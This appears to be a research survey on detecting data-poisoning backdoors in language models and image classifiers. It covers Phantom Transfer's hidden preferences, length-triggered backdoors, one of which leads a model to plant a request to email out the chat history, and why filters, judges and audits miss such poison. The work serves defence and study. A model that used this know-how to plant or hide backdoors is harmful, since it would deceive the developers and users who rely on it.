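The poisoned answers in Phantom Transfer don't openly mention their target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), but they make a model trained on them favour it. Draganov and colleagues measured the effect with 50 versions of a request to name a favourite religion, president, leader or country. They applied each defence to the four datasets and trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on what was left. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four targets and the average attack success across the 16 combinations of model and target.

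| Defence | Poisoned samples removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (for comparison) | 10% | 56% |
| Word filter, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word filter, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | none (all rewritten) | 36% |

Models trained on clean data named the target in 0.25% of answers on average. Every filter removed less than 6% of the poisoned samples. On a clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of the samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, which was more than the share of poisoned samples it flagged. Neither could distinguish poisoned data from clean data.

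The word filter removed samples with certain code formatting, and the oracle judge removed samples with some link to the target, such as an answer in the United Kingdom set that comforts a bereaved pet owner with "Oh, love, how dreadful". The detection rate was low partly because Draganov and colleagues had already cleared the data of open references to the target. It is more surprising that the remaining text still changed the models.

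In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that language-model auditors also struggled to detect poisoned data that teaches an AI agent to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. Even after repeated improvements to the auditors' instructions, only 4.5% of the items they flagged were real cases.

Paraphrasing was the most effective of the three methods against Phantom Transfer, reducing average attack success by about a third compared with random removal. But the results varied widely. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the Reagan effect from 78% to 24%, while the United Kingdom effect rose from 36% to 52%. That rise may be chance, since each figure comes from one trained model and 50 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points from question sampling alone.

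Paraphrasing the United Kingdom data removed some of its British wording, for example by changing "bin liners" to "trash bags". So the signal is probably not just British expressions, though other traces of British usage could have survived.

Paraphrasing can introduce a bias as well as remove one, so the choice of paraphrasing model matters too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, gave a model a preference for an animal and had it paraphrase text about other subjects. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Someone who checked only the meaning of the paraphrases would find nothing wrong, or would expect the opposite effect.

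Draganov and colleagues also tried four filters that look for outliers among sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each sample's content. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers, compared with 46% to 76% without any defence. This was a hard test, because outlier filters look for a small group that differs from a clean majority, and every sample in the main datasets was poisoned. The embeddings also came from a separate model, so the failure is weak evidence about filters that use activations from the model being trained.

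Finally, they trained a classifier on real poisoned samples for the same four targets, which few defenders could have. It sorted samples into five groups, one clean and one for each target, with about 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the Stalin effect in GPT-4.1 Mini but left attack success at 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom.

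The classifier was also best at recognising the Stalin samples, which suggests that it stopped the attack by finding the signal. The loss of training data is a less likely explanation, because the effect survived with the filtered United Kingdom set, which was less than half the size of the filtered Stalin set. Some of the poison therefore leaves a statistical trace in the text, although judges cannot detect it and a classifier needs labelled examples to learn it.

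### Questioning the trained model

A defender who misses the poison in the data can still question the model after training. Draganov and colleagues asked each model questions such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and a judge decided whether the answers seemed suspicious. They compared the simple version of the attack, aimed at Reagan, with a version meant to make the model favour Catholicism only when the question mentions Reagan. Mentioning the United States also made the model favour Catholicism, but less strongly, so this trigger works more like a topic than a fixed phrase.

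| Model | Simple attack: flagged | Triggered attack: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 without poison | 30% | 10% |

Questioning the model worked against the simple attack because the model's fondness for the target was always present. But a defender would often learn that something was wrong without learning what. The judge recognised that someone had steered the model's attitudes in 60% of evaluations for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% for any model.

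The triggered version mostly escaped detection because the questions did not contain the trigger. The judge still found Gemma-3 suspicious in 80% of evaluations, but never identified a backdoor from its answers or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The comparison with the control is most reliable for Gemma-3, because the control, the only unpoisoned model in the test, was also a Gemma-3. For the other three models, some of the difference from the control could come from the underlying model rather than the poisoning.

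Other audits did worse on the simple attack. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, scored the poisoned models 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for "needs attention" under its default instructions, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4, within the same range. Having the model complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results and was possible only for Gemma-3 and OLMo-2.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that defenders should supplement data-level checks with audits of the finished model and methods that examine its internals. Their experiments support the use of audits only for the simple attack, and they did not test any method that reads the poisoned models' activations.

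### Is Phantom Transfer a case of feature reuse?

Several results fit the idea that the poison evokes associations the models already have. The effect crosses between model families, so it does not require two models with the same starting weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest that, during pretraining, different models learn similar links between a target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. When they ran the experiment with 30 public figures, the effect tended to be stronger for figures the model already favoured, although this trend became noisy in the largest model.

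Another experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which the poison works only by passing on a single feature direction. Draganov and colleagues computed a direction in a model's activations associated with fondness for the target and added it while the model wrote answers. The answers openly expressed that fondness, and the researchers did not filter them. If the simple version were right, training on these answers should have worked at least as well as training on the subtler poison. Instead, the trained models usually named the target or a related term less than 20% of the time, far less often than models trained on the poison. The result does not rule out feature reuse, because adding the direction may have degraded the text, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction.

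Showing reuse directly would require identifying the features that carry the attitude in a poisoned model and finding the same features active when a clean model discusses the target. Draganov and colleagues did not do this, and they say the features responsible are unknown. Phantom Transfer is therefore a possible case of feature reuse, supported only by evidence from the models' behavior.

A follow-up suggests that the poisoned trait can be detected. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the clean and poisoned Phantom Transfer datasets to test GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait without a prior description of it. They also point out that unwanted traits can spread without an attack. A model that learns from another's answers can pick up traits such as political censorship, even after developers remove the samples that obviously display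 them.

The defence results have a narrow scope. Most of the experiments concern attitudes towards a target, although in a smaller test a model claimed to be conscious 56% of the time after training on poisoned data, compared with 16% after clean training. The answers are all short, which restricts the attack to data where short answers are normal. The researchers thought the samples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern that the judges missed.

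### The same samples in a different dataset

The main Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned, but a real attacker would usually control only part of the data. In tests with mixed data, the strength of the effect depended on the share of samples that were poisoned rather than their number, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. A defender with enough trusted data could therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by adding clean samples.

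Dilution can strengthen other backdoors. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when it received that instruction, about the same as before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16%. Without the instruction, the rate did not change, so the clean data had helped create a backdoor.

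According to Clarke and colleagues, this happens because a model has little reason to link the bad behaviour to the instruction rather than the task if the instruction accompanies every example of the task. Clean examples of similar tasks without the instruction show that the task alone does not call for the behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the instruction. The researchers found the same pattern in several other settings, including a model that generalises from archaic bird names and a classifier of handwritten digits.

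Checking a batch of data in isolation can miss a backdoor that forms only when the batch is combined with other data. A developer might fine-tune a small test model on a new batch, find no change in its behaviour and add the batch to the training set, where it could produce a backdoor together with the existing data. The evidence comes from small models and datasets that the researchers constructed, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. But it gives developers a reason to test the complete mixture as well as its parts.

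### A trigger that no word reveals

A trigger doesn't have to be in the words of the input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to the input's length. A transformer has to represent each token's position to take word order into account, so every transformer has information related to length before any poisoning. In tests on four language models, the backdoors worked more than 96% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on other inputs.

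Researchers tested what triggers the backdoor in one of these models, a version of Gemma-3 whose backdoor responds to inputs of at least 90 tokens. They gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. When they added the same amount to every number, the model chose the attacker's label 24% of the time, about as often as that label is correct. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the figure to 82%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. Filling the input with tokens that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor therefore depends on the relative positions that the attention mechanism also uses to track word order in ordinary text.

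Three existing defences had little success against it, for different reasons:

- ONION deletes words that a language model finds surprising. Even at its strictest setting, the backdoor still worked 90.5% of the time. The small reduction came from shortening the inputs, which took some of them below 90 tokens.
- BAIT searches a finished model for a suspicious target output. It flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones.
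- STRIP perturbed each input by mixing it with other text. Each mixture was about 60 tokens longer than the original, so for inputs of 65 to 70 tokens it set off the backdoor and exposed it. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the mixtures were mostly too short, and the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one.

The activations contain a trace of the backdoor. Wen and colleagues trained probes to tell long inputs from short ones at each layer. In a clean model, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the model discarded unneeded information about length. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 through the last layer. A defender could look for this difference, but would already have to suspect that the backdoor used length and have a clean model for comparison.

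Wen and colleagues think a defender who suspects that length is the trigger can detect the backdoor by asking the same question in shorter and longer forms and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Without such a test, ordinary use might set the backdoor off. A backdoored model produced a planted request to email out the chat history in 1% of simulated conversations below 500 tokens and 78% of those with 700 or more.

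Someone reading the training data would not see the length trigger but might see its effect. The basic version of the attack uses dirty-label poisoning, so a judge that checks answers might notice the wrong labels. A word-frequency filter would have no trigger word to find. These are expectations, because Wen and colleagues did not test any filter on the training data.

Data that hides the trigger in another way can also pass inspection. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) report in *SteganoBackdoor* that fluent poisoned samples without the trigger word often get through conservative data filters.

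### Working back from a bad output

Reading the data is much easier after the backdoor has fired once, because the defender then has an example of what it does. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a system built for this situation. CodeTracer takes a programming assistant's unsafe code and the prompt that led to it, and looks for the training files that taught the model to write that code.

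CodeTracer works in three steps. A language model first describes the unsafe code in general terms, including what makes it dangerous and how else someone might write it. An encoder (a model that turns code into a list of numbers) then compares the unsafe code with every function in the training files. The score of a file is the similarity of its closest function:

score(file) = max over its functions of cos(unsafe code, function).

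Taking the maximum matters because an average would hide a few unsafe lines in a long file. Finally, a language-model judge reads the 500 highest-scoring files and decides whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight backdoor attacks and three kinds of security flaw. The training set had 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the 24 combinations, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. After the files it identified were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Tracing one bad output took less than a minute and cost about $0.33.

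CodeTracer's false positive rate is very low largely because its judge reads so few files. In one case, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. But the judge reads only 500 files, so the rate could never exceed about 0.6%, however poor its decisions were. It wrongly flagged about 8% of the roughly 480 clean files it did read, and only about a third of the files it flagged were poisoned. Losing 40 good files out of 80,000 hardly matters to a defender who wants to clean the data, but one who wants to find out who planted the poison would have mostly innocent suspects.

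CodeTracer also remained accurate with 8 million clean files and against two attacks designed to evade it. But methods that search the training data without an example of the bad output did poorly on the same kinds of backdoor. Gao and colleagues report that a standard code scanner and a language-model detector were both ineffective, and that clustering the model's representations could not separate poisoned files from clean ones.

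The example helps because the poisoned files contain the same unsafe behaviour as the output. Many backdoors that reuse features should also meet this condition, although Gao and colleagues tested only code. For instance, the poisoned samples for Gaperon's French trigger switch language just as the output does. A search for French text alone would return many harmless web pages, so the description would have to mention the mid-sentence switch. The method would probably fail against Phantom Transfer, because when a poisoned model names Catholicism as its favourite religion, no poisoned sample contains a similar statement.

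CodeTracer cannot prevent the first harmful output, and someone has to recognise that output as harmful and report it. A false report could also direct the search at harmless files. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly and suggest that a person review the reports before a trace begins.

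## Can a model's activations and gradients pick out poisoned training samples?

A poisoned sample that looks harmless to a reader may still affect a model differently from a clean one. Several methods therefore run each training sample through a model and judge it by the resulting activations or gradients. The older methods first train a model on the suspect data, use it to find and remove the poisoned samples, then train again. The embedding-based filters that failed against Phantom Transfer used a separate model, which was less likely to represent the poison strongly than a model that had learned the backdoor.

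### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the best-known of these methods for image classifiers with dirty-label poison. The method works on one class at a time.

1. The defender trains a classifier on all the data and records the activation h of every image in the class at a late layer.
2. The defender centres the activations by subtracting the class average, m, from each one.
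3. A singular value decomposition of the centred activations gives the direction v along which they vary most.
4. Each image gets the score [(h − m) · v]², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number expected to be poisoned, and retrains from scratch.

The method works if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean activation. The covariance of the whole class is then

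(1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term exists only because there are two groups with different averages. It adds variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the line between them, and if that is large enough, the line becomes the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues proved that removing the highest scores separates the groups almost completely when

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where σ² is the largest variance within either group along any direction. With 5% poison and σ = 1, the averages must be at least 11 units apart. With 0.5% poison, they must be about 35 units apart.

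Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. In their main results with 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven, and after retraining the backdoor was gone. It also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class, which increased the natural variation. It did not work on raw pixels, so it needed the trained model's activations.

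They attribute the separation to the wrong labels. If a picture of a plane is labeled "bird", the mark is the only thing in it that predicts the label, so training amplifies the model's response to the mark. If the picture does show a bird, the bird itself predicts the label, and the model relies less on the mark.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for two groups of samples within a class instead of scoring images along one direction. The method takes the class's activations at the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is poisoned. An unusually small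 cluster is one sign, but a more reliable test is to train a new model without the cluster and use it to classify the samples left out. If it gives most of them a different label, they were probably mislabelled.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 59% for clustering the raw images. The method also separated the two groups perfectly in a set of film reviews, where the poisoned samples were positive reviews with a made-up signature at the end and a negative label. The retrained model classified 95% of the suspicious reviews as positive.

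Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples stand apart because they still resemble the class they came from. If so, the test should miss clean-label poisoned samples, because they come from the class they are labelled as and a model trained without them should give them the same label again.

SPECTRE corrects a weakness in spectral signatures, which score samples along the direction of greatest variance even though that direction can be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 4 along a direction that tracks the size of the animal in the picture, and a variance of 1 along the direction that separates poisoned from clean samples. If 5% of the samples are poisoned and the two groups' averages are 6 units apart, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 1.7, to the variance along the separating direction. The total of about 2.7 is still less than 4, so spectral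 signatures would score the images by animal size.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the signal commonly lies in such low-variance directions. The method estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a poisoned minority, and then rescales the activations so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the natural direction shrinks from 4 to 1, and the poison direction, at 2.7, now stands out. Because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, SPECTRE first reduces the activations to fewer dimensions.

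SPECTRE also changes the score. If h is a rescaled activation and S is the covariance of all the rescaled activations in the class, the score is

hᵀQh / trace(Q), with Q = exp[ α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1) ].

When α is 0, this measures distance from the centre equally in all directions. When α is very large, it measures distance only along the direction of greatest variance, as spectral signatures do. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance without ignoring the rest. In one test with 500 poisoned images, α = 4 caught all of them, while using only the top direction missed 118.

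These methods are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to score potentially poisoned samples. Papers on newer defences also use activation clustering as a baseline.

### Poison that does not form a separate group

All three methods assume that the poisoned samples in a class form a separate group, and that this group is the minority. This assumption can weaken when the condition |Δ|² ≥ 6σ² / ε is harder to meet. Clean-label poison can reduce Δ, because the samples belong to the class. A trigger made of ordinary features can increase σ, because clean samples also vary along those features. Rare poison reduces ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may succeed even when it is not met.

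*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that were correctly labelled and did not visibly contain the trigger. The researchers specified which class to examine, and the method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned images among roughly 800. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, whereas flagging 135 at random would have caught around 15. The poisoned images were evidently closer to the centre of the class than many clean ones.

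Clean-label poisoned samples can still form a group in layers other than the last. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares activation clustering with its own method, which collects unusually high or low activations from every hidden layer instead of only the last. The method then divides the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the more compact one, on the reasoning that poisoned samples share a trigger while clean samples have little in common. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method caught.

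| Poison | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, wrong labels | 99.5% | 100% |
| Pattern blended into the image, wrong labels | 0% | 100% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0% | 100% |

FLARE wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the clean images in these tests. The middle row shows that activation clustering can miss poisoned images even when their labels are wrong. The bottom row may exaggerate how hard clean-label poison is to detect. Hou and colleagues set the poisoned share of the data at 10%, which is the size of one CIFAR-10 class. If they used that share for the clean-label attack too, they poisoned every image in the target class, and a method that works class by class had no clean images to compare with the poisoned ones.

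FLARE's success doesn't show that it can detect feature-reusing backdoors, because the triggers in these tests were artificial patterns or distortions. Such a trigger appears in the poisoned images but not in the clean ones, so FLARE has a difference to detect even when the labels are correct. The composite backdoor, which activation clustering and spectral signatures missed completely in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, would have been a harder test.

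*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines a more extreme case, in which triggers work on models that nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images that included such triggers from entirely clean sets. The images were test data rather than training data, but the result shows that inputs can have a backdoor-like effect without forming a visible cluster.

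### Why can a backdoor survive when most of the poison is gone?

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) used ordinary objects as triggers. They searched two large image collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, wheels, chairs and chainlink fences. They gave images containing the trigger object the attacker's label, so this is dirty-label poisoning. Most of the models had been trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and had probably learned to represent many such objects before the poisoning.

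Four existing defences did badly on six of these datasets. Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned images and STRIP found 4.0%, while Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's label in 16% of the models. Spectral signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but when Wenger and colleagues removed everything it had flagged and retrained, attack success fell by only 4% on average.

They do not explain the gap, but other results suggest a reason. Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends on how many poisoned images remain, and it may need very few. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Hayase and colleagues, attack success was 89% with 250 poisoned images and still 63% with 125, and the attack became ineffective only at around 64. If a defender started with 500 such images and removed 65% of them, the remaining 175 would easily be enough for a working backdoor. In one of the tests by Tran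 and colleagues, spectral signatures caught 77% of 250 poisoned images, missing 57, and attack success fell from 74% to 2%. A fairly small difference in detection rate can therefore determine whether the backdoor still works.

False alarms can strengthen a backdoor, because removing clean images from the attacker's target class raises the share of poison among those that remain. Hayase and colleagues found that when there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defence removed clean images and produced a model with a stronger backdoor than one trained with no defence.

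Wenger and colleagues don't report a false positive rate alongside the 65% detection rate, so the figure is hard to interpret. A filter that removed a random 65% of a class would also catch about 65% of its poisoned samples, and the poisoned share of the remaining data would be about the same.

Their datasets may also have violated the assumption that poisoned images are a minority of the target class. In their standard set-up, a fifth of all training images were poisoned and given the target label. With about ten classes of equal size, clean images of the target class would make up only 8% of the training set, so the class would contain 2.5 poisoned images for every clean one. The class average would then lie closer to the poisoned images, and clean images would tend to score higher. The poor results therefore cannot be attributed to natural triggers alone. Comparing an artificial trigger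 with a natural one at the same poisoned share would show how much of the failure is due to the trigger.

### Gradients instead of activations

*GradSentry* avoids the need for a group by scoring each sample separately. It is designed for fine-tuning language models and analyses the gradient of the output layer, the matrix of weights that turns the final activation into scores for every possible next token. For one training sample, this gradient is

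G = Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ,

where h_t is the final activation at position t, p_t contains the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and e_t is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. The more wrong the prediction, the larger that token's contribution.

GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and columns of G to save computation and finds the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strong the gradient is along separate directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is their normalised entropy:

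H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. With only four singular values, the divisor is log 4 instead, so values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.51, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.99. The method assumes that a clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also create a link between trigger and output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

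To choose a threshold, GradSentry estimates a smooth curve of how the scores are distributed. Ideally, the curve has one peak for clean samples and another for poisoned ones, and GradSentry sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the samples poisoned. The table gives the results by attack type. Its last two columns, calculated from the reported scores, show the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

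| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Poison caught | Flagged samples that were poisoned: WebQA | Flagged samples that were poisoned: other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 85–99% | 100% | 56% | 95–100% |
| Fixed sentence | 50–99% | 100% | 58% | 95–100% |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 91–96% | 100% | 54% | 95–100% |
| Bible style | 99–100% | 100% | 55% | 95–100% |

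Attack success after filtering was zero in all 16 combinations. On clean data, GradSentry removed 11% of the WebQA samples and less than 1% of samples from the other datasets. It also caught all the poisoned samples at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Two methods that rely on clustering did much worse when most samples were poisoned, as expected, since they assume that most samples are clean.

These results are only weak evidence about the backdoors that are hardest to find. *GradSentry* tested no clean-label attack and no trigger defined by meaning, such as a topic or a profession. The Bible-style trigger comes closest, since style is a property of the whole text. But in all four attacks, the poisoned answers contain the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A word-frequency filter should find such a phrase easily, so the tests don't show that gradients reveal anything a text check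 would miss.

GradSentry worked best at the output layer, which supports the view that it detects the strange output rather than the trigger. With the automatic threshold, the best feed-forward component in the middle of the network caught all the poison only by flagging essentially every sample, although a threshold chosen with knowledge of which samples were poisoned did much better. *GradSentry* reaches a similar conclusion from attacks designed to evade the method, finding that the malicious link dominates the gradient whatever else the sample contains. The method caught all of those attacks too, but the paper leaves attacks that optimise directly against the method's score for future work.

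The formula for G also suggests a simpler explanation, that part of what GradSentry detects may be the length of the answer. Each token contributes one term, so a gradient from a few tokens can have only a few nonzero singular values. If training counts errors only in the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a four-token answer cannot score above log 4 / log 16 = 0.5, and an eight-token answer cannot score above 0.75. Adding a link makes a short answer much longer and raises this limit. Comparing poisoned answers with clean ones of the same length would test this explanation, but *GradSentry* reports no such comparison.

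Either explanation would make feature-reusing poison harder to catch. The answers in Phantom Transfer are short and contain no added text. A correct answer in a clean-label sample may be close to what the model would already have predicted. The Gaperon samples might be easier to catch, because a model that has not yet learned the backdoor assigns low probability to the first French words after the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested GradSentry on these samples.

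### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A defender who cannot identify individual poisoned samples might still learn what the dataset as a whole would do to a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict this before any training. They run the samples through the untrained-on model and average the activations at the last token of each sample, layer by layer. Then they ask the model test questions while adding the average, f, to its activations a:

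a′ = a + αf.

If the samples share a faint association with Ronald Reagan, for example, the average should retain it while unrelated details partly cancel out. Adding the average may make the model more likely to name Reagan as its favourite leader. The method relies on associations the model already has, so it should work better when a backdoor reuses the model's existing features.

As in Phantom Transfer, people and language models had removed visible references to the target from the datasets. Neither a keyword search nor a language-model judge predicted any bias. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

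| Target | Before training | Predicted | After actual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of change for three of the four targets, but greatly underestimated the Reagan effect. For New York, it predicted a rise, but training caused a sharp drop. Training on normal data caused the same drop, to 0.8%. Something about fine-tuning itself therefore changed the model's answer, and the average activation did not reveal this.

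Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four other datasets. They correctly predicted that the rate would rise from 40.8% in every case, but the predicted order of the datasets was wrong. The two datasets with the highest predicted rates, 52.1% and 47.3%, produced the smallest actual rises, to 44.9% and 41.9%. The method may warn that a dataset is risky, but these results give little reason to use it to rank datasets by risk.

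Choosing the strength α is also difficult, because too large a value makes the model produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result, but a defender who did not yet know the outcome could not choose α this way. The defender would also need to ask about the right subject, since a question about favourite animals would not reveal a preference for Reagan.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments include no trigger, so they do not show whether the method can predict a backdoor. Test questions without the trigger might get normal answers, as they often did when Draganov and colleagues questioned models poisoned with the triggered version of Phantom Transfer. If only a few samples were poisoned, their effect would also nearly disappear in the average, the same problem that rare triggered inputs cause for feature clamping. Every sample in the biased datasets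 carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues leave mixed data and scoring individual samples for future work.

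## Is there any general way to tell a planted feature from a natural one?

Every defence so far relies on a particular sign of planting, such as a wrong label, a separate cluster of activations or a strange output, and a feature-reusing backdoor can lack any one of these. A general method would have to recognise planted features without relying on a particular sign. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible.

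### Hats on cats

Defences such as SPECTRE draw on robust statistics, whose guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the correct label, "cat", in place. A model trained on these images leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture of something else contained a hat. The reasoning behind the example goes like this:

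1. A collection of photographs could contain many cats in hats because an attacker added the hats, or because people like to photograph cats in hats.
2. If the images and labels are the same in both cases, training produces the same range of models, with the same activations and gradients.
3. A detector that sees only the data and the models trained on it must therefore give the same answer in both cases.
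4. In one of the cases that answer is wrong, so the detector either misses an attack or accuses an honest dataset.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10 models.

The probability of an attack depends on what the defender assumes about attackers and honest photographers. Suppose one dataset in 100 is poisoned. If attackers and honest photographers are equally likely to produce this many hatted cats, seeing them leaves the probability of an attack at 1%. If the defender instead believes that an attacker would produce such a set one time in ten and honest photographers one time in 1,000, the probability rises to about 50%. The defender has to get both of those estimates from outside the dataset.

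Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than proving a theorem. Their argument rules out a detector that works for every trigger and every dataset, but it does not show that detection fails in practice. A coloured square in the corner of 500 photographs is unlikely to have an innocent explanation, so a defender who assumes it was planted will usually be right. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so traces of editing might have revealed them too.

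The table lists the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues find behind existing defences, and how each can fail.

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples form a separate group in the activations | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | An attacker who expects the defence can avoid forming a group |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | A hat is large but looks natural |
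| Poisoned samples do not help the model on clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Clean-label samples can help |
| Features with many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Certified defences that train separate models on parts of the data | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

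They define a feature as any yes/no property of an input, and its support as the training examples that have the property. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

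Adding a picture of a rare dog breed to the training data greatly improves the model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes little. A trigger has no effect when there are no poisoned samples and works well when all of them are present, so its effect, g, must rise steeply somewhere in between. The formal assumption is that, at a chosen fraction of its support (the number of training samples that contain it), the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature with equally large support.

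To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every image z they then fitted a linear formula,

output on z ≈ sum of w(z, j) over the images j in the training half,

where w(z, j) estimates how much training on image j helps the model with image z. The strength of a feature is roughly the average help that images with the feature give one another, minus the average help they get from all other images. If triggered images add 0.05 to one another's output and the rest add 0.001, the strength is 0.049.

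The defender does not know which images have the trigger, so the method searches for a group of images that help one another as much as possible. Finding the best group would take too long, so the method starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the total help within the group. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that keep appearing in the resulting groups get high scores, and the defender removes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

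Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate, using dirty-label and clean-label attacks with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. The scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Models retrained without the removed images classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When only 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean.

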